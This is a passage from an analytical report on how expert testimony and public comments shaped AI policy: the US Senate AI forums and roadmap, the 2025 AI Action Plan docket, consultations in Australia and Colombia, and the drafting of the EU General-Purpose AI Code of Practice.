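Ng called the calculation illustrative, and its result depends heavily on the second and third figures. Each has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If developers train rival systems by similar methods, a flaw in one may well be present in the others. Suppose the others then fail to stop the rogue system half the time, and a system with that much freedom gains the means one time in ten. With Ng's first figure unchanged, the result becomes 500 times higher, at one in 20,000. His method helps show where two people disagree, but it can't settle the disagreement without evidence on each step.

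Casado (2023), a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that predictions of doom come with little or no data and could lead to misguided regulation. Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared the fear of AGI with the fear that a particle accelerator at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But she accepted that policymakers cannot tell which experts are right. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to define AGI, devise tests for it and plan a response in case anyone built it.

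Russell and Bengio asked for much more. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, wanted developers to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. Because "safe" is hard to define, he suggested starting with a few "red lines", such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. Regulators would remove any system that crossed one from the market. Bengio (2023), one of the researchers who developed modern machine learning, asked in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that developers of potentially catastrophic systems prove them safe before full training as well as before deployment. He wanted the state to register such systems and hold an off-switch. He suggested treating the amount of computing power used in training as a first sign of danger, because nobody knows what a model can do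 until it exists.

The main dispute was over who bears the burden of proof. Russell and Bengio thought developers should not release a powerful system unless they can show it is safe. Ng replied that nobody can prove AI will not kill everyone, just as nobody can prove that radio waves leaving the Earth will not attract hostile aliens. He opposed rules based on a model's size, which he likened to regulating electric motors by horsepower, and wanted rules for particular applications such as medical devices. Russell objected that none of the sceptics could say how to control a system more capable than its makers, which he thought they would need to know before dismissing the risk.

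Other guests wanted to start with present harms. Okezue Bell, president of the technology group Fidutam, argued that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into larger dangers, so working on them would also reduce long-term risk. In *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*, the Washington Examiner reported Senator Young's view that there are many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that he wanted a way to measure them.

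Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points he thought everyone could agree on. AI has good and bad uses. Open-source competition could help safety if the leading developers took a more open approach. The government must "create and enforce guardrails" against short-term and long-term risks. It should also help speed up research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

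### What reached the roadmap

The hosts published the roadmap five months later. The table compares the roadmap with the main requests guests made in writing for the session on risk.

| Request | Text of the roadmap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must show that a system is safe before release (Russell, Bengio) | Companies should test in detail and withhold systems that fail industry standards. Committees should work out when to require evaluation before deployment | Voluntary, with a legal duty left for study |
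| Proof of safety before full training (Bengio) | Nothing equivalent | Missing |
| Registration and a regulator's off-switch (Bengio) | Committees should explore whether companies and government need a centre for sharing information about risks | Both missing |
| A computing-power threshold (Bengio) | Committees should consider rules based on capabilities, and explore proxy measures where tests fall short | Reduced to a possible stopgap |
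| Red lines, with removal from the market (Russell) | Committees should review whether to ban or tightly limit more uses of AI | Left for study, without the removal rule |
| Money for agencies to measure risks (Ng) | Funding for testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including the US AI Safety Institute | Kept |
| An institute to define and detect AGI (Omaar) | Committees should define AGI with experts and assess its likelihood and risks | Task kept for study, institute missing |

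In the roadmap's chapter on risk, the senators make six requests of committees. Only one is for legislation, which would support research. In the others, they ask committees to support, investigate, explore or consider something, or to develop an analytical framework. Their firmest language on testing concerns AI that the government buys for its own use. They said the government "must ensure" that this AI receives appropriate testing and evaluation. They also suggested that committees might, "if necessary", require testing for some high-risk uses, case by case.

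Neither side got the risk threshold it wanted. The senators noted that guests had proposed regulating by computing power, number of parameters or type of use, and chose to focus on what a model can do. This was closer to Bengio's position than to Ng's, because the senators accepted that a model might need regulating before anyone puts it to a particular use. They did not name a capability that would trigger a duty. The chapter on national security came closest, proposing a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear secrets.

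The roadmap kept long-term risk as a subject for inquiry, but its recommendations do not mention alignment research, which Schumer had described as key to reducing existential risk. The session's full title had been "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", but the roadmap calls it "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The roadmap's list of research topics under "trustworthy AI" consists of transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability and security. A separate request for research on the risks of AI capabilities could include alignment but does not require it.

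On liability, the senators asked committees to consider "whether there is a need" for new or clearer standards for developers, deployers and users. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Miller that most guests at the sixth forum agreed that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. The roadmap contains neither that principle nor the guests' argument over whether Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what users post, should also protect companies that offer generative AI.

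The requests for money were far more precise. The senators wanted federal spending on non-defence AI to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, and wrote that everyone at the second forum had agreed to spending on that scale. They took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. Because the figure predates the forums, they may have strengthened support for it but didn't produce it. The roadmap also backs bug bounties, which reward people for finding security flaws, but the four hosts had already put a bug bounty programme in a bill they introduced around the time they announced the second forum, well before the session on risk. Without a public first draft of the roadmap, an investigator can show that a request matches the final text, but rarely that the request influenced it.

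The roadmap's purpose, to identify "areas of consensus", may partly explain its weak language on safety. A new legal duty needed broad agreement, so a guest who opposed one only had to disagree. The national security session supports this reading. Guests there discussed faster security clearances for technology workers, and the roadmap urges "swift processing". The ACLU and the Brennan Center objected to exempting military and intelligence agencies from AI safeguards, and the roadmap does not propose ending those exemptions. But consensus can't be the whole explanation, because the broad agreement on liability that Jain described did not reach the roadmap either.

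Civil society groups including the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech responded to the roadmap in May 2024 with a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They objected that the process had favoured industry and that the senators had offered large sums for AI development instead of enforceable protections. The guest lists support the first complaint for the opening and national security sessions, but much less for those on elections or privacy. The second complaint is stronger because the roadmap gives a figure and a target for spending but neither for any safety duty.

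The senators' defence was that they had never meant to write the law themselves. They described the roadmap as a complement to the committees' work and "not an exhaustive menu of policy proposals". After the last forum, Rounds told reporters that it was time for the committees to step in. The defence is partly reasonable, because Senate committees draft most bills. But guests who had asked for a testing duty would have to make their case again to several committees, none of which was obliged to respond to what they had said in December.

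Federal law now addresses at least one of the roadmap's requests. The senators supported considering legislation against distributing intimate images without consent and against other harmful deepfakes. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including ones made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them on request. This does not show that the forums led to the Act, and the Act does not require anyone to test a model before release.

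### The open hearings of 2023 and 2024

While the forums met in private, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned some of the same people in public. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied its six "Oversight of AI" hearings, which produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Seven of the 21, including Russell, Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, also attended a forum. The hearings left a much better record, because anyone can read what a witness said and which senator asked the question. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the official record of the first hearing, lists 13 senators as present, compared with six at the forum on risk.

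Leach says that witnesses at the open hearings "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry and puts industry's share at ten of sixteen, but her table lists 21 people. She classes eight of them (38%) purely as technology industry. Adding three whom she places partly in the industry, including Bengio, and two who used to work in it brings the total to 13 (62%). Three others represented media companies or their trade associations. "Overwhelmingly" is therefore too strong unless former employees and academics with industry ties count as industry. But nobody in the table came from a union or a civil rights organisation, while unions alone had 16 places at the closed forums. By this measure, the forums included a wider range of people than the hearings did.

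Leach identifies three beliefs in the transcripts that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. Altman, for example, said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. When some experts called for a pause in development, Blumenthal replied that he did not think a pause would happen.

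Leach grouped short passages into themes and quoted representative ones. Her quotations are good evidence that witnesses and senators talked in similar ways, but she does not report how often each belief came up or how often anyone challenged it. She also does not compare the testimony with any bill, so the study can't show that these beliefs changed a law. Some senators may have held these beliefs before the hearings.

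Some people who expressed these beliefs also supported strict regulation. Leach cites Russell's statement to the subcommittee that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion as an example of the first belief, but Russell was also among the guests who asked for the strictest rules at the forum on risk. According to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, a senator at one of the hearings spoke of an "inexorable" flow of development and then proposed licences for companies doing high-risk AI work, along with testing and audits by independent bodies. The roadmap that followed the closed forums does not propose licences, and it encourages committees to support auditing standards but does not ask them to make audits compulsory.

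## Public comment: who writes in and what survives

On 6 February 2025 the White House invited anyone to suggest what its forthcoming AI Action Plan should contain. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, ran the call with the National Science Foundation and NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research. The call closed on 15 March. After officials removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions, 10,068 responses remained, according to NITRD's official docket page, *Comments Received in Response to*.

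This was a request for information, so OSTP had no legal duty to respond to the comments. The plan the White House published on 23 July consists mostly of tasks for federal agencies. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that such a plan has no force of law. It can still affect the law if the president turns parts of it into executive orders or Congress enacts them.

### One docket, several headcounts

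The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) that about 93% of the comments (9,313) came from individuals. About 40% of these people wrote anonymously or under an obvious pseudonym, and about 95% wrote about AI and copyright, often about AI's effect on artists. IFP judged more than 90% of the individual comments extremely short and without substance, and concentrated on 721 submissions from organisations. It used software to extract 4,784 separate recommendations from those submissions.

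Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted the same docket differently. They counted 16 comments from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "civil society", and discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Their "civil society" category is broader than the usual sense of charities, campaign groups and voluntary associations. They used a language model to sort the comments and instructed it to include individuals, universities, governments, large companies outside the technology sector such as JPMorgan Chase and Boeing, and every trade association, even those that represent technology companies. The civil society total is within five of IFP's count of individuals, but this is a coincidence, because the two groups are different.

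Without the discarded comments, civil society in this sense made up 97% of the docket, and technology companies and their investors 3%. But by IFP's count, 755 comments came from someone other than an individual, and 265 technology companies and investors would be about 35% of those. This second percentage is rough because two teams sorted the comments separately, and it still excludes trade associations, banks and manufacturers, but it is the better measure of whether business dominated the docket.

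The respondents chose themselves and nearly all the individuals wrote about one issue, so the responses can't be a representative snapshot of American opinion, although Carvão and colleagues also call them one. Some individuals probably used a template. Tran and colleagues reproduce two almost identical letters, one from an animation artist and one from a small-business owner. Both writers introduce themselves as "an everyday American" and accuse OpenAI and Google of seeking special exceptions from copyright law.

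People who raised technical safety concerns are harder to count. Carvão and colleagues had the model assign each comment up to two of six "worldviews", including "Safety Advocate", for people who put long-term and catastrophic risks first, and "National Security Hawk". They found little safety advocacy in industry, with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as the notable exception. But they instructed the model to apply the "National Security Hawk" label to any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition. A company that wanted models tested for whether they could help someone make biological weapons, and justified this by rivalry with China, could easily get that label instead of the safety one, or get both.

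IFP avoided this problem by sorting requests instead of outlooks. It found 605 recommendations, or 13% of the total, about gathering evidence of AI's risks, including required testing by developers or outside auditors, incident reporting, and funding for interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs. Most of these requests came from outside the companies that hold most of the evidence. IFP also noticed that frontier model developers tended to avoid the subject and write about infrastructure, deregulation and engagement abroad. Both analyses found this using different methods, so the finding is probably sound.

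### The evidence commenters supply

Tran and colleagues looked at what commenters offer to support their requests. They searched the Federal Register for AI terms, got 208 results, and kept the 40 dockets that were closely related to AI and had led to an official response, such as guidance or a report. Some of the 13,698 comments in those dockets came from NITRD's site, so the Action Plan docket probably supplied most of the total.

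They then removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. Next they removed near-duplicates, unreadable files and supplementary attachments. Individuals had dominated the dockets until the length cutoff, but businesses were the largest group among the 2,664 comments left, with 709, or 27%.

The cut-off is reasonable for a study of citations, since short comments rarely cite anything, but it would be a poor rule for an agency deciding what to read, because a security researcher can report a serious flaw in one paragraph.

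Tran and colleagues used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited. They estimated how many sources each group would cite in comments of equal length, adjusting for organisations that comment often and for differences between dockets. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 and trade associations 1.7. Individuals cited 38% fewer than businesses. The study's civil society category excludes individuals and trade associations.

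Universities stood out most for citing research articles, which they did about eight times as often as businesses (7.84 in the study's text, 8.16 in a figure). The text and figure also differ slightly on the ratio for government bodies citing government sources (3.33 and 3.41), but neither mismatch affects the ranking. A more serious limit is that the statistical model behind these comparisons by source type covers 26 of the 40 dockets.

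Trade associations cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as individual firms did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. If so, anyone who reads only the firms' comments will underestimate the industry's legal expertise.

The study also tested the common suspicion that companies fill dockets with their own research. More than half of the 779 organisations in this part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, and businesses were not reliably more likely to do so than other organisations. Thirty-eight commenters (13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations) produced 55% of all the self-citations. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that business commenters refer to their own research most often, but their own table contradicts this.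 Of the research works that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. However, about 64% of businesses' self-cited research consisted of preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone probably do not cause information capture through sheer volume of technical material. They also class civil society groups as honest brokers, who widen the options, and businesses as issue advocates. Their data support the first conclusion better than the second, because a campaign group can cite forty papers that all favour the same ban. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their sources and cannot tell how the citations affected regulators. Many of the dockets have not yet produced a regulation on which to test influence.

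Counting citations also undervalues evidence that only a developer can supply. In its comment on the Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It had found this in internal tests and checked it in exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes. It also reported that R1, a freely available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about turning biology into weapons, even when the questions showed clear malicious intent. Few outsiders could have given the government either finding, but the two would add almost nothing to a count of sources.

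These disclosures also weaken the argument that companies will discuss worrying test results only in private. Anthropic put both results in an open docket, although it had already published the one about Claude, and the other was about a competitor.

### What the Action Plan took up

OSTP published no draft of the plan, so nobody can calculate an uptake rate for it, any more than for the Senate's roadmap.

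The IAPP compared the plan with the 755 comments from organisations and found that the plan included three popular requests: education and retraining for work with AI, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and the private sector. Many organisations also supported the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The plan keeps the framework but would remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

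The plan omits three other popular requests: guidance on copyright, a proposal for a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. Some of its most prominent items had little support in the comments. For example, only a few organisations prioritised fighting "woke AI", but the plan would bar the government from buying language models with "top-down ideological bias".

Copyright shows how little the number of comments mattered. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals raised it, but the plan does not mention it. Short, repetitive letters may have had less influence, as seems to happen in environmental rulemaking, but that can't be the whole reason for the omission, because the IAPP found that numerous organisations had raised copyright too. In his speech launching the plan, President Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation.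 So the administration had a position on the commenters' main concern but left it out of the plan.

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, reached a similar result using software that identifies the topics in a large collection of texts. Individuals wrote mainly about AI's effects on life, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. This is useful evidence of whose subjects got into the plan, but much weaker evidence of whose requests did, because comments for and against compulsory security tests share a topic. The finding that individuals had little success, which the IAPP also reached, is firmer, because a request can hardly have succeeded if the plan never mentions its subject.

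### Tracing the safety proposals

Anthropic's comment is a good one to trace because it makes specific requests about testing and security. IFP's summary covers what other organisations recommended. The table compares both with the plan's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and policies.

| Request | Text of the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the AI Safety Institute (Anthropic) | The institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), helps with evaluations, security and research | Kept under a new name |
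| Develop national security evaluations of powerful models, with their developers (Anthropic) | Agencies support the science of evaluation and build places to test systems. National security assessments are among the plan's priorities | Kept as work for the government |
| Require developers to test for critical national security risks, if evidence shows that such risks exist (Anthropic) | No such duty | Missing |
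| Use defence research money to make models more robust and explainable (IFP's summary) | The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) leads a programme on interpretability, control and robustness | Kept, with no sum attached |
| Open channels for sharing threat intelligence between AI laboratories and intelligence agencies (Anthropic) | The Department of Homeland Security sets up a centre for sharing AI security threats across critical infrastructure | Kept in a different form |
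| Set security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI (Anthropic) | Agencies write standards for high-security data centres, for military and intelligence use | Narrowed |
| Require or allow laboratories to report security breaches and malfunctions (IFP's summary) | Agencies add AI to their incident-response plans and encourage the sharing of information about vulnerabilities | Voluntary |

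The plan's research programme is the closest match to the comments. Commenters had named DARPA as a suitable funder, and the plan puts DARPA in charge. In its comment, IFP had called for "R&D moonshots" on the reliability and security of AI. The plan also asks for a forthcoming national research strategy to prioritise these subjects, and for a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses.

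Assessments of how the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* treats interpretability differ sharply. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes major investment in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, lists interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" that the plan overlooks. The White House plan does give the subject its own heading, but the section names no budget or deadline. ARI's "major investment" therefore describes what the programme could become, and AEI's complaint is reasonable if the gap it has in mind is one of scale.

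The plan also changed the justification for the research. Safety researchers usually want interpretability to detect dangerous behaviour in models. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the plan's reason is that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in high-stakes national security work. The same research could serve both purposes, but an agency following the plan's reasoning might fund work that makes military systems dependable and neglect work on whether a model is deceiving its developers.

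The threat-sharing centre shows how hard it is to credit a proposal to any one commenter. Anthropic had asked for channels like the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that already serve other critical industries, and the plan proposes an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center". But the investment firm True Ventures had proposed a body with the same name in its own comment, as Carvão and colleagues record. True Ventures strongly opposed regulation of startups, so people on both sides of the argument over regulation could support this safety measure. The centre would also serve critical infrastructure operators in general, whereas Anthropic had wanted a direct line between AI laboratories and the intelligence agencies.

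Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its comment. The table shows that the two overlap, but not that the comment caused the overlap, and any organisation that lobbies has a reason to present agreement as influence. Anthropic added that strict export controls and standards for transparency in AI development were still needed.

The clearest omission from the plan was a duty on developers to test their systems. Anthropic proposed such a duty if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and said the government should first build the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence. This was more cautious than the call for mandatory evaluations that Carvão and colleagues attribute to it. The plan provides for some of that capacity but doesn't say what finding would justify a duty to test, so evidence of such risks wouldn't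 trigger one. Other commenters had asked for required testing outright, or for responses worked out in advance that would take effect as evidence of danger accumulated, but the plan included neither.

The safety proposals that survived were therefore mainly those the government could carry out itself or companies could join voluntarily. Officials rejected or ignored proposals that would have required developers to act. This difference matters more than the number of matches in the table, because a plan can adopt five requests for research and meetings without changing what any company must do before releasing a model.

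Requests about infrastructure were more successful. Anthropic had asked for faster permits for data centres and power lines, and for the use of federal land. Other organisations wanted more exemptions from environmental review. The plan includes all of these and names the statutes and procedures that agencies should use. The president also signed three executive orders, which bind federal agencies, on the day the plan was released. According to the IAPP, they dealt with data centre permits, exports of American AI and "woke AI" in government. None was devoted to testing models for dangerous capabilities or to interpretability.

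### Had the president already decided?

President Trump called for the plan in Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January 2025, two weeks before public comment opened. The order made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. According to NITRD's page for the docket, the plan also aims to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. When the White House published the comments in April, it again linked its request for them to the president's order on "removing barriers" to American leadership.

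The order is the nearest thing to a text from before the consultation, so it helps separate what comments could have changed from what officials had already chosen. Many companies asked for lighter regulation, and the plan promises it, but so did the order, so those matches should not count as evidence that comments influenced the plan. The same caution applies to energy. Anthropic's comment praised the administration for making domestic energy supply a priority from its first day, so officials needed no persuading on the general point, though comments may have supplied details.

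Google, Meta, OpenAI and several investors wanted federal law to override state rules on AI, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defended the states' efforts. The plan leans towards the companies. It directs agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's "regulatory climate" and to limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. But it also says the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws, and it has no legal force to override them. The White House had separately backed a moratorium on state AI regulation, which failed in Congress. The companies may have encouraged this policy, but the docket can't show whether they did so through their comments, through private contact or not at all.

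Public comments seem most likely to have influenced the plan on interpretability and control. The order's one-sentence statement of policy did not mention either topic, commenters asked for both in some detail, and the plan includes both with a lead agency that some commenters had suggested. This evidence is still circumstantial, because OSTP's own staff may have wanted the research or heard the idea in a meeting. Internal drafts and meeting logs could show where the idea came from.

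The order seems to have set the plan's direction but not all of its contents. It named national security as a goal, which gave safety advocates grounds to argue from, and Anthropic based most of its testing proposals on national security. The order also did not formally rule out a testing requirement, since a requirement can be both burdensome and necessary. But anyone who proposed one had to persuade officials whose instructions began with removing barriers.

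Congress could still act on what the plan left out. On 14 January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) questioned Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, about implementing the plan. Its questions for the hearing included how Congress could support the plan's recommendations and what complementary legislation it should pass on matters the plan did not discuss. That legislation could include a testing duty, but legislators who pursued one would have to start again, much as they did after the Senate's forums.

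### Consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia

The Action Plan docket was unusually large, and its politics unusually clear from the start. Aaronson and Moreno studied three smaller consultations under other governments, all of which contributed to official reports or plans rather than directly to statutes.

The American consultation concerned the risks and benefits of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, took comments in February and March 2024, following an order from President Biden. Australia's industry department had consulted on "safe and responsible AI" from June to August 2023. Colombia's science ministry opened its draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI to comment for nine days in early 2024.

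| Type of respondent | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 161 (36%) | 1 (1%) |
| Companies | 30 (9%) | 106 (24%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities, research bodies and think tanks | 25 (8%) | 66 (15%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profits | 17 (5%) | 65 (15%) | 3 (4%) |
| Trade associations | 9 (3%) | 30 (7%) | Not listed separately |
| Government bodies and staff | 0 | 5 (1%) | 8 (11%) |
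| Other | 4 (1%) | 14 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total classified | 326 | 447 | 73 |

Australia received 510 submissions, but 63 were confidential, so the table covers only the published ones. The figures come from Aaronson and Moreno's table. The percentages in their text differ from these and add up to more than 100.

Colombia's figures are not really comparable with the others because the ministry used a form for individual people that asked which sector they worked in. A professor writing on her own behalf would count under academia there but could easily count as an individual in the United States. The near absence of individuals in Colombia's figures is therefore partly due to the form. In a Canadian federal consultation that asked whether people were responding for an organisation, 83% of respondents were individuals, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*.

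The design of each call also affected who could contribute. NTIA posed nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. A specialist could pick out the relevant ones, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the number and detail of the questions confused some people. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia gave people two months, a discussion paper and a virtual town hall that 345 people attended. During that period, a public inquiry reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government unlawfully used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more willing to take part.

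They conclude, on uneven evidence, that none of the three governments was truly responsive and that policymakers did not really use the comments to change policy.

In the American case, the claim that comments had no effect rests mainly on NTIA's failure to explain how it used them. On 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period ended, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns". Aaronson and Moreno found that its report, published in July, acknowledged the consultation but did not show how comments had influenced the conclusions. That is a fair criticism of the agency's explanation, but showing that the comments had no effect would require tracing particular requests into the report.

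Colombia looks worse. The ministry published its final roadmap on 12 February 2024, six days after the consultation closed. It said in the document that public input had "improved" the roadmap, but Aaronson and Moreno found the structure and content of the draft intact, with no changes marked as coming from the consultation. When they asked, the ministry replied that its technical team had carefully analysed the responses and incorporated relevant contributions. The ministry could have read all 73 responses in six days, but it hardly had time to reconsider a national plan. It had also consulted academics and business leaders before writing the draft, so those groups may have influenced the plan before the general public had anything to comment on. Comparing the two versions clause by clause would show whether the ministry made the changes it described.

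The verdict fits Australia least well. In January 2024 the government published an interim response that summarised the comments, referred to particular submissions and set out what it would do. It answered the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual, among others. After some submissions urged specialised oversight, the government set up a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails for AI and committed to exploring a permanent advisory body. Aaronson and Moreno report that the feedback influenced the creation of the group, yet they give Australia the same rating as the other two countries.

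The Australian case is fairly strong by the tests used for uptake. Participants made a request, the government then took a matching step, and officials explained the connection. The main doubt is whether the department had already been planning an expert group. The change settled who would advise the government but not what developers would have to do. The group operated until 30 September 2024 and could recommend guardrails but not impose them. People who had asked for specialist oversight could point to a result, but anyone who had asked for a binding safety test would now have to persuade the experts as well.

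## The EU Code of Practice: open drafting with separate meetings for AI companies

Thirteen outside experts in the European Union wrote a regulatory document, while Australia's expert group could only give advice. Their General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for models like those behind ChatGPT. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), but the companies that develop these models also had separate meetings with the drafters. The experts released three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025, so outsiders can follow a clause from one version to the next, which they can't do for the Senate's roadmap or the American AI Action Plan.

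### Why the AI Act needed a code

Article 55 of the Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The companies must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. But the article does not specify which risks to look for, how thorough the tests must be, or whether anyone outside the company should run them. Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, is responsible for getting the codes written.

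The nine experts responsible for the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to a statement that accompanies *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the final text. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

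Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) noted that following it would not be conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Signing is still the easier route. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) points out that a company that refuses must do extensive work to show that its own methods satisfy the Act equally well. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance think tank. The Commission can also approve the code through an implementing act, which is binding and would give the code general validity in the EU.

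### Earlier advice on the Act

In 2018, well before the code, the Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to advise it on AI, and they wrote ethics guidelines. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, helped draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The guidelines, published in April 2019, listed "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger protested in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry had dominated the group, and called the result "ethics washing". The AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of social scoring but exempts AI that serves only military purposes.

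The Commission's open consultations reached far more people. Its 2020 white paper on AI, a discussion document published a year before the proposed Act, drew more than 1,200 responses. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) uses consultation responses to compare what different groups outside government wanted, though it does not measure whether they got it. Every type of group expressed concern about AI and supported some form of regulation. Businesses were less concerned than the others and preferred laxer rules, and this gap was wider in countries with strong commercial AI sectors.

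Negotiators settled the Act's rules for general-purpose models in private. In December 2023, representatives of the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission bargained for 36 hours, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The investigation argues that the negotiators severely weakened most of the binding duties on these models and left important protections to a voluntary code. Article 55 still binds every company it covers, whether or not the company signs the code, but much of the detail did move into the code, and lobbyists then turned their attention to it.

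### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office called for participants and written views at the end of July 2024. It received 427 submissions, which formed the basis of the first draft, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a summary by the American think tank CSIS. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September. The online meeting was open only to eligible stakeholders who had signed up by 25 August, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

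The participants joined four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance within companies. The AI Office chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Yoshua Bengio, who had been a guest at the US Senate's forum on risk, chaired the group on technical safeguards and helped write the text.

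The chairs published a first draft in November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. They invited written comments on each draft and received 354 on the first. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, a date the chairs missed by about ten weeks. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they admitted that they had lacked time to consider everything, so an unchanged clause did not mean they had rejected a request to change it.

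The drafters also left an unusually good record. In the first draft, they listed open questions they wanted help with. In the second, they explained their changes in boxes after most of the safety commitments, often including what respondents had asked for. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), a critique by a network of pro-democracy organisations, objects that it remained unclear how the drafters had used civil society's comments. This criticism is fair for individual submissions, because the boxes don't name anyone. But the boxes do describe the main disagreements between companies and other participants, which the White House did not do for the Action Plan.

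### Who could speak to the drafters

Everyone in the plenary could attend working group meetings and send written comments, but they had little chance to speak in the meetings. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where others voted on them, and that the AI Office normally took the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or type comments, only react with emojis. Sometimes the deadline for requesting a speaking slot passed before they had received the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

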